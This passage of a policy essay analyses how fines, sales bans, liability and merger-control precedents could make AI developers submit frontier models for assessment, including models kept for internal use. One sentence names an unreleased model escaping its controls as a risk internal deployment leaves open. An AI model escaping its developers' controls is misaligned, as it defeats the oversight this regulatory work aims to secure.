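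The second step is the weak one. Article 2(1) applies the Act to models only when a company places them on the market, and the idea that internal service counts as placing a model on the market comes from a recital. A recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it, as Pistillo points out about a different recital. Alder could also reply that nothing had happened in the EU if only engineers in San Francisco used the assistant. Pistillo's answer is that the Act also covers systems abroad whose output people use in the EU, which might include research results that Alder sends to Dublin. The Commission's guidelines can't settle these questions, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

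Article 2(6) also excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law between scientific and product-oriented research. Building a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific research, while building a model that helps train the company's next commercial product would be product-oriented. He admits that the distinction is blurred, since a general discovery may end up in a product a year later.

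All this matters most for models that are never released, because a developer's duty to assess systemic risks covers the whole life of any model that reaches the market, including earlier use by staff. That earlier use can last months, as it did with GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for six months before releasing it.

The American texts are more explicit about internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and the Future of Privacy Forum lists decisions about internal use among the subjects a developer's published safety framework must address. But the report on a particular model is due only when the developer deploys it, so the developer need not publish one for a model that stays inside the company, even though the general framework covers that model.

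### The incentive to keep a model internal

A duty triggered by release may encourage companies to hold back their strongest models. This argument holds only if assessment makes release more expensive, a strong model is valuable to its developer even without customers, and the duty doesn't cover internal use. Suppose Alder would earn €100 million from a new model if it released it and €70 million if only its own staff used it. Without a duty, Alder releases the model. If release requires an assessment that costs €42 million in fees and lost sales, Alder would earn only €58 million by releasing it, so it keeps the model for internal use.

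Alder might then have a model that wrote its software and helped train its successors, but that no outsider had examined. Keeping the model internal would protect the public from customers who might misuse it, but not from the model escaping its controls or a thief copying the weights. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety events, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

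The second premise is plausible. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that it had no plans to release the model (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to sell. But training is very expensive and these companies need revenue, so for most models internal use is probably a poor substitute for customers. The result for Alder holds only because €70 million is so close to €100 million.

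In November, Mills reported that people inside and outside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Some wanted to stop training new models. They doubted anyone could make the models safe enough to release, and Mills doesn't mention regulatory burden as a motive. The account shows that people are seriously considering keeping models internal, but it is not evidence that assessment duties push companies towards doing so. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

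If that is right, the obvious fix is to apply the duty to internal use as well. In the example, release would again be the better choice if assessing an internal model cost more than €12 million. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would require testing before internal use.

Such a rule needs its own definition of when the duty begins. Staff have to run a model to test it, so the law can't forbid all use before the assessment. But if the law exempts testing, a company could describe months of ordinary work as testing. A clearer trigger might be the first time the model can change the company's code without a person's approval, or when more than a certain number of employees have access.

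Internal use would also be harder to detect than a public product launch, because a regulator would learn of it only from the company, an inspection or an employee who spoke up. The draft federal bill would set up a confidential channel for reporting catastrophic risks from a developer's own use of its models and forbid retaliation against employees who lawfully reported violations of federal AI law.

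## How a threatened penalty changes the decision to submit

A developer whose model falls under the duty still has to decide whether to obey. Economists treat this as a business decision, in which a company may judge that breaking the law is worth the penalty. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and money elsewhere. He meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery. On this view, offenders have ordinary motives but face different gains and losses from other people.

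### The deterrence condition

A penalty deters a developer from skipping the assessment if

p × F > G.

G is the developer's gain from not complying, F is the monetary penalty, and p is the probability that a developer that skips the assessment will have to pay it. The expected penalty is pF. The probability p is lower than the chance that the authority notices the violation, because the authority also has to open a case, prove the violation and win any appeal.

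A month of testing would have cost Alder €42 million and saved it €10 million in expected compensation, so its net gain from skipping the testing (G) is €32 million. If Alder had a 50% chance of having to pay a fine, a fine above €64 million would change its decision.

The condition shows which fines deter, but not how large a fine should be. *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) and a later dictionary entry, *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), survey the theory that grew out of Becker's essay. The entry gives the standard formula for the fine, h/p, where h is the harm from the violation. When Alder skips the test, the total expected harm is €50 million, so with an even chance of payment the fine should be €100 million. A violation then costs Alder €50 million on average, equal to the total expected harm, so Alder would skip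 the test only if it gained more than that.

A 90 per cent chance of paying €900 million gives the same expected penalty as a 30 per cent chance of paying €2.7 billion. Raising the fine costs the authority almost nothing, whereas detecting more offences means paying more investigators, so in the simplest version of Becker's theory the cheapest policy is an enormous fine that the authority rarely imposes. This policy is poorly suited to AI models because the law usually caps the fine, the company may not have the money, and, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, people regard a huge penalty for a modest offence as unfair.

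A developer's attitude to risk also affects its decision to submit. Becker mentions a common opinion among judges that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and shows that this would follow if offenders liked taking risks. Nobody has measured whether AI developers like taking risks, but a company that has staked billions on being first, with investors who can lose only what they put in, may well act as if it does. If so, a regulator should put its effort into raising the chance that developers who don't submit are penalized.

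### Five threats against one early release

Suppose that Birch, a much larger invented developer, has an annual turnover of €30 billion, and the law requires an assessment that takes 30 days. Birch gains €20 million for each day it releases early, so skipping the assessment would gain it €600 million. The authority has a 90 per cent chance of imposing whatever sanction the law provides. These figures are invented, except that the highest fine uses the EU's cap of 3 per cent of turnover for general-purpose models.

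| Threat | Expected gain from skipping | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine at the 3 per cent cap (€900 million) | €600 million | €810 million | Birch submits |
| Fine at a tenth of the cap (€90 million) | €600 million | €81 million | Birch skips |
| €1 million a day for 30 days | €600 million | €27 million | Birch skips |
| Order stopping sales after d days, no fine | €60 million | None | Birch skips, for a small gain |
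| The same order with the €90 million fine | €60 million | €81 million | Birch submits |

The daily penalty, a form some American bills use, fails to deter Birch however many days it runs, because Birch earns €20 million for every €1 million it risks. The penalty would have to exceed about €22 million a day to work at these odds.

The order to stop sales works differently, by taking away the gain. Birch sells the model for d days, withdraws it, and then waits out the 30 days it tried to avoid, so it spends 30 days off the market either way. If a day's sales are worth as much next month as today, Birch gains nothing when the order arrives, whatever d is. Its only incentive to skip assessment is the 10 per cent chance that no order comes, which is worth €60 million. A fine of €90 million, which would not deter Birch by itself, is enough when combined with the order. The cost of refunding customers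 might also be enough.

Birch could limit the damage by submitting the model on launch day, so that the assessment ran while sales continued. It would then lose only the days between the order and the end of the assessment, and would keep €20 million for each of the first d days. To deter it, the fine in millions of euros would have to satisfy

F > 20d + 67.

The authority would need to threaten a fine of more than €167 million if it issued an order after five days, more than €467 million if it did so after 20 days, and €667 million if it issued no order before day 30. Each day of delay adds €20 million to the required fine.

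Delay also makes a fine less of a deterrent. If Birch can earn 10 per cent a year on its money, a €900 million fine paid four years later is worth about €615 million today. Multiplied by 0.9, that is €553 million, which is less than the gain, so a fine that would deter Birch if paid immediately no longer does. Adding interest to the fine would solve this, but officials would still not have had the assessment when they needed it four years earlier.

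An order protects the public even if it deters no one, because it takes the model off sale. Polinsky and Shavell call this incapacitation, and their examples include a business that loses its right to operate in a market. But if a model's weights are already on a public download site, an order would stop new official downloads without removing the copies people already have.

The calculation also assumes that the authority makes no mistakes about who broke the rule. Suppose it investigates with probability p, clears a guilty company with probability a, and fines a company that complied with probability c. The condition then becomes

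(1 − a − c) × p × F > G.

Wrongful fines weaken deterrence because a company that may have to pay anyway gains less by obeying. If a is 20 per cent and c is 10 per cent, the threat of the maximum fine is worth €567 million instead of €810 million, and Birch skips the assessment. Some wrongful fines are likely because estimates of training compute can be very uncertain.

### The premises of the argument

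The argument that a penalty will make developers submit their models has five premises:

1. The authority finds out when a developer has not submitted a model.
2. The expected penalty exceeds the gain.
3. The company can pay.
4. The people who choose the release date suffer when the company pays.
5. The authority is willing to use the penalty.

A developer that cares only about money will submit its model if all five conditions hold. One that also has moral reasons to submit may do so even if some of the conditions fail.

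A legislature can't easily know in advance whether the expected penalty exceeds the gain, since only Birch has a good estimate of what an early release is worth. If early customers stay for years, €20 million a day could be far too low. The statute also gives only the maximum fine. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that regulators find stringent penalties for isolated failures difficult to justify, since no system of governance can prevent every risk. Their enforcement policies often suggest that a company that followed official guidance will only have to fix the failure. This leniency makes sense for an accident in a well-run company, but releasing a model without submitting it is normally a deliberate choice, so a regulator should find a heavy fine easier to defend.

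### Missing submissions and misleading ones

A public release is hard to hide, because officials can compare the models on sale with the list of submissions, and rivals have good reason to report a missing one. The assumption that regulators will detect a failure to submit is therefore strong when a well-known developer launches a new flagship model. It is weaker when a model stays inside the company, or when the developer says its model falls just below a compute threshold.

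*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar decision for a company that holds personal data in India. Complying costs 100 million rupees a year. A violation exposes the company to a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion, with a 15 per cent chance that a breach occurs and leads to a sanction. The expected cost of a violation is therefore 525 million rupees, over five times the cost of complying. Complying would still cost less if the chance were only 3 per cent. The book concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine.

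That conclusion depends on the maximum fine being 25 times the cost of complying. For Birch, the maximum is only one and a half times the gain, so no fine within the cap can deter it unless p is above two thirds. Both the size of the fine and its probability therefore matter. Also, the Indian company pays only if a data breach occurs, whereas a developer that launches without submitting breaks the rule that day.

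Suppose Birch submits the model but leaves out an alarming test result. Reporting it would have meant another 20 days of repairs, at a cost of €400 million. The file looks complete and arrived on time, so officials have perhaps a 20 per cent chance of discovering the omission. At those odds, the maximum fine of €900 million is an expected penalty of only €180 million, and deterring Birch would take a fine of more than €2 billion. A penalty that reliably gets developers to submit can therefore still leave them with a strong reason to mislead.

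Severe penalties for minor violations can also leave no harsher penalty for worse ones. Polinsky and Shavell discuss this as marginal deterrence, the idea that someone who is going to break the law anyway should still have a reason to do less harm. For example, a kidnapper should have more to lose by killing the victim. If a late submission already carries the maximum fine, a developer that has missed the date risks no larger fine by releasing a model it knows to be dangerous. Lowering the fines for minor violations would restore that risk, but more companies would then commit minor violations. The authority could instead keep the fines similar and have its inspectors devote more time to the worst violations.

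Regulators can also deal with hidden violations by encouraging self-reporting. If Birch faces an expected fine of €180 million for its omission, the authority can offer to accept slightly less from a developer that confesses. According to Polinsky and Shavell, this barely weakens deterrence, because the developer expects to pay almost the same either way. Officials also learn about the dangerous result while they can still act on it, which is worth much more than the money.

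*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) looks for rules that discourage providers from submitting bad models. Providers pay a fee to enter the market, and one that knows its model falls short should expect to lose money by entering. The paper also considers providers that combine evidence strategically to get around the requirements. Its guarantees depend on companies calculating their chances rationally, and the rules don't physically stop anyone from releasing a model.

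### Companies that cannot pay

Raising a fine above the value of everything a company owns has no further effect. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person would lose the same $30,000 whether the accident did $30,000 or $100,000 of harm. Similarly, an electric company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only its $100 million. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

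A developer that could cause a disaster on the scale of a pandemic is in the same position as the electric company, however rich it is. Limited assets are less of a problem when the only question is whether the developer submits a model. Suppose a start-up with €50 million in assets faces a fine of €900 million, with p at 0.9. It can lose only its €50 million, so the expected penalty is €45 million. If skipping the assessment would gain it €32 million, as with Alder, the threat still works. If the gain were €60 million, no fine of any size would work.

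A related result from Shavell's mathematics supports duties with a clear way to comply. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes and taking more care only makes paying less likely, whereas under a negligence rule, a company that takes the required care pays nothing. The negligence rule therefore gives a poor company a stronger incentive to take care, and can induce proper care even when the company's assets are smaller than the harm it might do. A fine for failing to submit works the same way, because a company can avoid it entirely by completing one submission properly.

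The law could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules may exclude companies that ought to be allowed to operate. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that would do $100,000 of harm on average but could do several million dollars' worth in a bad accident. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who could easily pay for the average harm. Insurance avoids that problem, but it improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful the company is and set the premium accordingly. Frontier models are difficult to inspect, so an insurer would probably need the same tests as the regulator.

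*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers two opposite worries about frontier developers: that they may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, and that they may be too big for a government to let fail. Either would weaken a financial penalty. Making a parent company liable for its subsidiary can help when the developer has little money of its own. A sales order works just as well on a company that has no money.

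### Who pays, and who punishes

A fine on Birch falls on its shareholders, and perhaps on its customers if Birch can raise prices, but the executive who set the launch date may have earned a €5 million bonus for meeting it. The fine may still work, because a company that expects to pay has good reason to discipline its managers, for instance by taking the bonus back. Polinsky and Shavell add that the company can discipline them only with money, and a manager's savings are small compared with the harm one decision can cause. The threat of prison may therefore add some deterrence.

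An employer can agree to pay an executive's fine, which weakens it as a deterrent, but nobody else can serve the executive's prison sentence. As intermediate options, a regulator could bar a person from a senior job, or require an executive to sign each submission and accept sanctions for knowingly false statements. British financial regulation already has conduct rules for senior managers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that firms have to report breaches of these rules, which can lead to penalties.

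Personal liability can also make people too cautious. A manager who faced prison for misjudging whether an update was "substantial" might hold back dozens of harmless updates. The threat of prison suits deliberate concealment much better than an honest mistake about a vague definition.

The regulator's incentives may be the weakest part of the argument. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) includes regulators as players in a game with developers, users and commentators. The regulator pays for thorough audits and for punishing unsafe developers, and receives a reward for catching them. If the reward is too small, the regulator does better by not enforcing the rules. The regulator in this model also benefits when people adopt AI, for example through taxes on sales, which gives it another reason not to ban a popular product.

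Commentators can investigate the regulator as well as the developers, so inaction may embarrass the regulator. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), AI agents play a similar game in which users can see the regulator's reputation and refuse to trust AI systems when that reputation is bad. A government that wants people to adopt AI would then have a reason to enforce its rules. In the real world, few customers check a regulator's record before opening a chatbot, so pressure from the press and parliament probably matters more.

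The threat of a sales ban also becomes less believable with time. Withdrawing Birch's model two days after launch would annoy some early customers. A year later, hospitals and banks might depend on it, and the authority would hesitate to ban it. Birch knows this, so an authority that can't act quickly may have little power over Birch by the time it is ready to act.

A developer acts on its own estimate of p, the probability of a sanction. Polinsky and Shavell note that offenders may not know the real probability and may be slow to notice when the authority puts more effort into enforcement. When a regulator is new and has completed no cases, developers have almost no evidence for estimating p. One quick, well-publicised order could change their estimates more than a higher maximum fine would. An announced grace period like South Korea's gives them reason to put p close to zero.

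### Rules before release and lawsuits afterwards

If a penalty for skipping an assessment needs all this to work, a legislature might prefer to let victims sue. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; final version 1984) compares the two approaches on four points: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

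A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts most of this into mathematics. Each company knows the harm h that an accident would cause. Officials know only the average, so they set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the dangerous ones. Under liability, each company decides for itself, but it acts as if the harm were only

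q × min(h, y),

where q is the probability that victims sue, y is the company's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets.

If Alder had assets of €1 billion and a 40 per cent chance of facing a successful claim, it would expect to pay only €400 million for a model that could do €2 billion of damage. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that the usual remedy when injurers sometimes escape liability is to divide the harm by the probability of a successful claim and set damages at that amount. Here damages would be €5 billion, but this wouldn't change Alder's decision, because Alder can't pay more than €1 billion whatever the court awards.

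A fine for skipping the test can be much smaller. It only has to reflect the expected harm from skipping, €50 million, so at p = 0.9 the formula h/p gives about €56 million, which Alder can afford. This is the main economic argument for penalising the missing assessment itself. The fine can be small because the authority collects it from every developer it catches skipping the test, including the many whose models would never have hurt anyone.

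In Shavell's model, regulation does better than liability when victims are unlikely to sue, when companies have few assets, or when all companies pose about the same risk. Otherwise liability does better, but combining the two often works better than either alone. Officials can set a lower standard than they would without lawsuits, because the threat of being sued pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it. Adding lawsuits doesn't help if they are too weak to push any company beyond the standard.

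Frontier models fit both descriptions, depending on the harm. For fake intimate pictures or bad financial advice, a victim may be able to identify the company and the company can pay, so liability adds a good deal of pressure on top of a fairly basic assessment. For a biological attack, a successful claim is unlikely to cover the damage, so nearly all the pressure has to come from the pre-release rule, even though officials know least about these rare and extreme risks.

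Regulation also costs more to enforce, because officials have to check companies whether or not anything has gone wrong. Shavell (2012) shows that a negligence rule avoids this expense, since a court examines a company's behaviour only after harm has occurred. The saving would be large if officials otherwise had to check millions of small businesses. It matters much less for a few dozen models a year, each very expensive to train, and it would not justify waiting until after harm has occurred if that harm could be catastrophic.

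### Sanctions and rewards in AI races

So far Birch has made its decision alone, but in a race, its gain from skipping the assessment depends on what its rivals do. Han and colleagues have studied such races with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have done well. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers either follow safety precautions or ignore them to move faster, and those who follow them may stop when they see a rival getting ahead.

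The model has two important quantities. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one, and p_r is the probability that its neglect ends in disaster and costs it everything. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) identifies three regions:

- If p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s), safe development is better for the developers as a group, and it also spreads.
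- If p_r is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), safe development is better for the group, but unsafe development spreads.
- If p_r is below 1 − 1/s, unsafe development is better for the group and also spreads.

These boundaries follow from a calculation that assumes the final prize is much larger than the income earned along the way. If the prize is 1 and winnings are measured per unit of time, two safe developers get 1/2 each. Two unsafe ones finish s times as fast but lose everything with probability p_r, so each gets s(1 − p_r)/2 on average. An unsafe developer racing a safe one doesn't split the prize, so it gets s(1 − p_r) on average and the safe one gets nothing. Developers as a group do better being safe if s(1 − p_r) is less than 1. But unsafe behavior spreads if it pays better against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which happens when 3s(1 − p_r) is greater than 1.

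With s = 2, the boundaries are 0.5 and about 0.83. At p_r = 0.6, everyone would do better if everyone were safe, yet unsafe development prevails. A penalty can fix this by taking away part of the unsafe developer's winnings, but by the same calculation it would have to take more than 58 per cent of them on average. Because the penalty has to be weighed against the value of winning, a fine may be much too small even if it looks large compared with the cost of an assessment.

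At p_r = 0.3, the same penalty makes the developers worse off. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises the group's finding that unconditional sanctions can lower welfare in a short race and over-regulate beneficial innovation. This is a real objection to punishing every fast developer regardless of risk. But the calculation counts only the developers' gains and losses. Including harm to outsiders, which is the main reason for having a regulator, would shift the boundary in favour of safety.

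*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes letting developers choose whether to promise safe behaviour, and punishing those that break the promise. A developer of harmless products can stay outside the scheme. The proposal depends on dangerous developers having a reason to join, but a company that plans to cut corners can avoid the punishment by staying out.

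If the developer also receives a reward R for submitting, the condition becomes pF + R > G. A reward doesn't depend on catching anyone, but without a fine, the public would have to pay Birch €600 million per model to obey the law. A shorter assessment is a much cheaper inducement. If officials could finish in 10 days instead of 30, Birch's gain from skipping would fall to €200 million, and a fine of about €222 million would be enough. Hiring more examiners might therefore improve compliance as much as tripling the fine.

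In most newer models, stronger punishment favours safety, though this result partly follows from their assumptions. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users can pay to monitor developers, and weak enforcement allows unsafe developers to persist or even dominate. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies a company that sells other firms access to its model. Audits and fines raise the company's spending on safety, but they reduce profits from using the model and so may slow adoption. The analysis assumes perfect enforcement and sufficiently large fines, but a regulator facing Birch would worry about both.

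Whether companies keep holding back also depends partly on what they can see of their rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. A public list of AI models submitted for assessment would let Birch check that its competitors were waiting too, but only for the models they meant to sell.

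## Evidence on whether penalties secure review before market entry

There is little evidence yet on whether developers obey duties to assess AI models, because the duties are so new. The closest older example is merger control. A company that wants to buy another large company usually has to notify a competition authority and give it time to review the deal before completing it. Big mergers, like flagship model launches, are hard to hide and are usually worth more to the company the sooner they happen. Many of the companies involved can also afford heavy fines.

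### The American waiting period

Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act in 1976, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) enforce it. Before then, according to the agencies' *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*, companies often completed mergers before officials could examine them properly. Even if the government later proved a merger unlawful, the courts often would not undo it.

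Under the Act, the buyer and seller normally file documents about the deal and wait 30 days. If officials want to know more, they send a "second request" and get another 30 days once both companies have answered it. The companies may merge if officials take no action by the deadline, and officials who object have to go to court.

The maximum penalty is $53,088 for each day of violation, or about $19.4 million for a year. It normally rises with inflation every January, but the White House budget office (OMB) cancelled the 2026 increase in its memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* because a lapse in government funding had left a gap in the price data. Nearly a third of the mergers reported in fiscal year 2025 were worth over $1 billion, and for those a year's penalty would be less than 2 per cent of the price. Birch, the invented developer that gains €20 million for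 each day it releases early, would gain more from one day than it would lose to a year of penalties.

Companies nevertheless seem to comply. They reported 2,006 transactions that year, and the authorities received 31 late filings for deals that had already closed. There were 32 the year before, according to A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return*. The number of undetected violations is unknown, although officials watch the news and receive tips from competitors, customers and suppliers.

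The daily penalty is probably not the main reason companies comply. Complying usually causes little delay, since only 41 transactions, about 2 per cent of those eligible, received a second request, and most of the others had to wait a month at most. A company that skips the filing also risks a lawsuit to break up the merger, and may need the same officials' goodwill for its next deal. There is no comparison group of similar companies that faced no penalty, so the figures don't measure how much the penalty contributes. They do suggest that AI developers would accept a 30-day assessment more readily if it seldom led to further questions.

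The authorities also generally don't seek a penalty if a company with a clean record missed a filing inadvertently, corrects it promptly and has an acceptable explanation. In fiscal 2025 they brought three penalty cases, and none was mainly about a missing filing. In one, two oil companies under common management began running much of a third company's business before the waiting period ended, and the three agreed to pay $5.6 million. In another, the home health company Amedisys paid $1.1 million for falsely stating that it had fully answered the DOJ's requests.

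The third case, against the private equity firm KKR, ended in August 2026 with a $250 million penalty, more than 20 times the previous record. The DOJ alleged violations in at least 16 deals in 2021 and 2022. Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026) lists eight deals in which KKR allegedly altered documents, ten in which it omitted required documents, and two in which it failed to file at all, with some deals involving more than one violation. The daily penalty was small, but in its complaint, DOJ (2025) counted more than ten thousand days of violation across the 16 deals, for a maximum penalty of over $650 million.

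KKR admitted no wrongdoing and had called any omissions minor and unintentional. The penalty was for the filings themselves, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Record DOJ Penalty for Alleged “Systemic” HSR Violation* reports that neither authority claimed that any of the acquisitions had reduced competition.

KKR's $250 million penalty, though, deters less than its size suggests. The deals were worth more than $24.7 billion in total, according to Claims Journal (2026), so the penalty was about 1 per cent of their value, and it came four to five years after the conduct. KKR also announced that outside law firms would reimburse it in full. That may still improve future filings, because law firms that have just paid $250 million will check their clients' documents more carefully. If an AI developer's outside assessors had to pay for its false submissions, they would have a similar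 reason to be strict, but the developer would have less reason to avoid making them.

A smaller case from July 2026 resembles a developer keeping a model just under a compute threshold. The heart valve maker Edwards Lifesciences bought JC Medical from Genesis MedTech in July 2024 for $115 million plus possible later payments. Mergers below $119.5 million did not need a filing. But Edwards also invested $25 million in Genesis as part of the deal, and the FTC alleged that the companies had split the payment to avoid review. Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million, without admitting a violation.

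Edwards had a strong reason to hurry because it was also negotiating to buy JenaValve, JC Medical's only competitor. It announced the JenaValve deal almost immediately, and officials discovered the alleged violation only while investigating that deal, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtains record US$12 million penalty for HSR* (2026). If Edwards had wanted only JC Medical, the alleged violation might have gone unnoticed. A court blocked the JenaValve purchase in January 2026, which probably hurt Edwards more than the $10 million penalty did.

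### Illumina and Grail

The EU's maximum fine is much larger. A company that intentionally or negligently completes a merger before the European Commission has cleared it risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Competition lawyers call this gun-jumping. The best-known case involves Illumina, an American maker of DNA-sequencing machines, and Grail, a company Illumina had founded and spun off that was developing a blood test to detect many cancers early.

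In September 2020 Illumina agreed to buy Grail for $8 billion. Grail had no revenue anywhere, so the deal fell below the notification thresholds of the EU and every member state. But the Commission worried that Illumina might deny its machines to Grail's rivals, who needed them for their own tests. It invited national authorities to refer the merger to it under Article 22 of the EU's merger law. France did so, and five other countries joined.

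The Commission accepted the case in April 2021 and began an in-depth investigation on 22 July. On 18 August, while the investigation was still under way, Illumina announced that it had completed the purchase.

The Commission later found that Illumina's decision to close the Grail takeover early was calculated. Illumina had weighed the risk of a fine against the fee it might owe if the takeover failed, and had considered the profits it could make by closing early, even if it eventually had to sell Grail, according to a copy of the Commission's press release in Risk & Compliance, *Illumina and GRAIL fined for implementing their acquisition without prior merger control* (2023). The break-up fee was $300 million, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission’s record gun-jumping fine on Illumina serves as warning to merging*.

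In July 2023 the Commission fined Illumina about €432 million ($480 million) and Grail a symbolic €1,000. Illumina's fine was the full 10 per cent of its 2022 revenue, according to *EU Illumina-Grail Fine Cools Cos.' Merger Control Approach* (Cisnal de Ugarte and Fleischer, 2023). *European Commission Levies Record Fines on Illumina, GRAIL Merger* (Proffitt, 2023) reports that Illumina called the fine unlawful, but also "expected and accrued for over the last year". The company had set aside $453 million, according to Mondaq's *Did Illumina know the record gun jumping penalty was coming*.

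Those figures show why even the maximum may not have been enough. If Illumina had thought it had an even chance of paying $480 million, the expected penalty would have been $240 million, less than the break-up fee alone. The fine would have outweighed the fee only if Illumina had put the chance of paying above 62.5 per cent, and that ignores whatever it hoped to earn from Grail. (Illumina couldn't have known the exact maximum in 2021, because it depended on later revenue.)

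The Commission's orders limited the damage. On 29 October 2021, 72 days after the purchase, it ordered Illumina to keep Grail separate, fund it and not exchange confidential information with it, with minor exceptions. It banned the merger in September 2022 and ordered Illumina to dispose of Grail in October 2023. Illumina completed the separation in June 2024, keeping 14.5 per cent of the shares. The FTC had also ruled against the merger, so Illumina was under pressure from both regulators to let Grail go.

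The case collapsed on 3 September 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country can't refer a merger to the Commission if its own law gives it no power to examine that merger. A lower court had ruled the opposite in 2022. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024) explains that the notification thresholds are an important guarantee of legal certainty, because companies must be able to work out easily whether a deal needs review.

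Three days later the European Commission withdrew the ban, the fine and all its orders, and conceded in *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188* (2024) that it had never had jurisdiction. Illumina (2024) announced that the fine was no longer payable, but by then Grail was an independent company.

The Illumina case is better evidence that doubt about a regulator's authority weakens a penalty than that rich companies ignore valid penalties. The Commission's findings do support the view that Illumina treated the fine as a cost of closing its deal early, and the cap made the largest possible fine easy to estimate. But Illumina also believed, correctly, that it owed the Commission nothing. A company confident of its legal position might close early even if it would never break a rule that clearly applied to it.

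The same doubt could affect AI rules. A developer whose flagship model is far above a written compute threshold can't expect a court to excuse it as the Court of Justice excused Illumina. A court is more likely to excuse a developer when officials apply an older power to something the legislature didn't clearly cover, such as a model that only the developer's staff use.

Even when the Commission's authority is clear, it is slow to impose merger penalties. In October 2026 it fined Kingspan, a maker of building materials, €40 million for misleading it during a merger review in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *EU slaps €40m penalty for false claims in construction sector merger* (2026). It opened a gun-jumping investigation into the French media group Vivendi in July 2023 and brought charges two years later. In September 2026 Vivendi was still preparing its answer to further charges,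 according to MLex's *Vivendi to answer latest EU gun-jumping chargesheet 'in coming weeks'* (2026). An AI developer might replace its leading model several times over periods this long.

### Studies of fines and inspections

Merger cases show how individual companies behaved, but not what they would have done under a different penalty. To learn that, researchers have to compare places or periods with different levels of enforcement.

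In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution from just over 200 large American pulp and paper mills, which had permits with numerical limits and reported their own discharges every month. They estimated how a mill's chance of exceeding its limits changed after the state's regulator fined that mill or another one nearby. An additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year. Mills that had not been fined responded almost as strongly as the mill that had, so almost all of the improvement came from the regulator's reputation. Non-monetary sanctions, such as warning letters, had no detectable effect.

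This is the most encouraging result for AI regulators, because there are only a few frontier developers, they follow each other's legal troubles closely, and one fine could change what all of them expect. But a mill makes much the same decision every month and can see from its own meters whether it has complied, while a developer makes a few large decisions a year. Each of those decisions is worth far more to the developer than a month of slightly dirtier water is to a mill, so deterring a developer would take a far larger fine. The study also measured compliance with a limit that already had an agreed test, and AI assessments often lack one.

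Fines can also increase the behaviour they are meant to deter. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began charging parents 10 shekels, then about $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. The other four introduced no fine. At the centres with the fine, late collections rose over the following weeks to about twice their earlier level and stayed there after the centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week.

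One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, but after the fine was introduced they saw lateness as a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents had been unsure how the centre might react, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. The second explanation fits AI companies better. A developer may fear many kinds of trouble if it releases an untested model, until it learns from a new law that the worst outcome is a fine of $20,000, roughly the maximum in South Korea. A law with a tiny fine could therefore deter untested releases less than having no law at all.

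Applying the result to large fines would be a mistake, because ten shekels was less than the cost of an hour's babysitting. The centres also did not threaten to exclude a child whose parents were repeatedly late. An authority that can both fine a developer heavily and take its model off sale is in a much stronger position than the centres were. The sample was also small, at ten day-care centres, and the customers were families rather than companies with legal departments.

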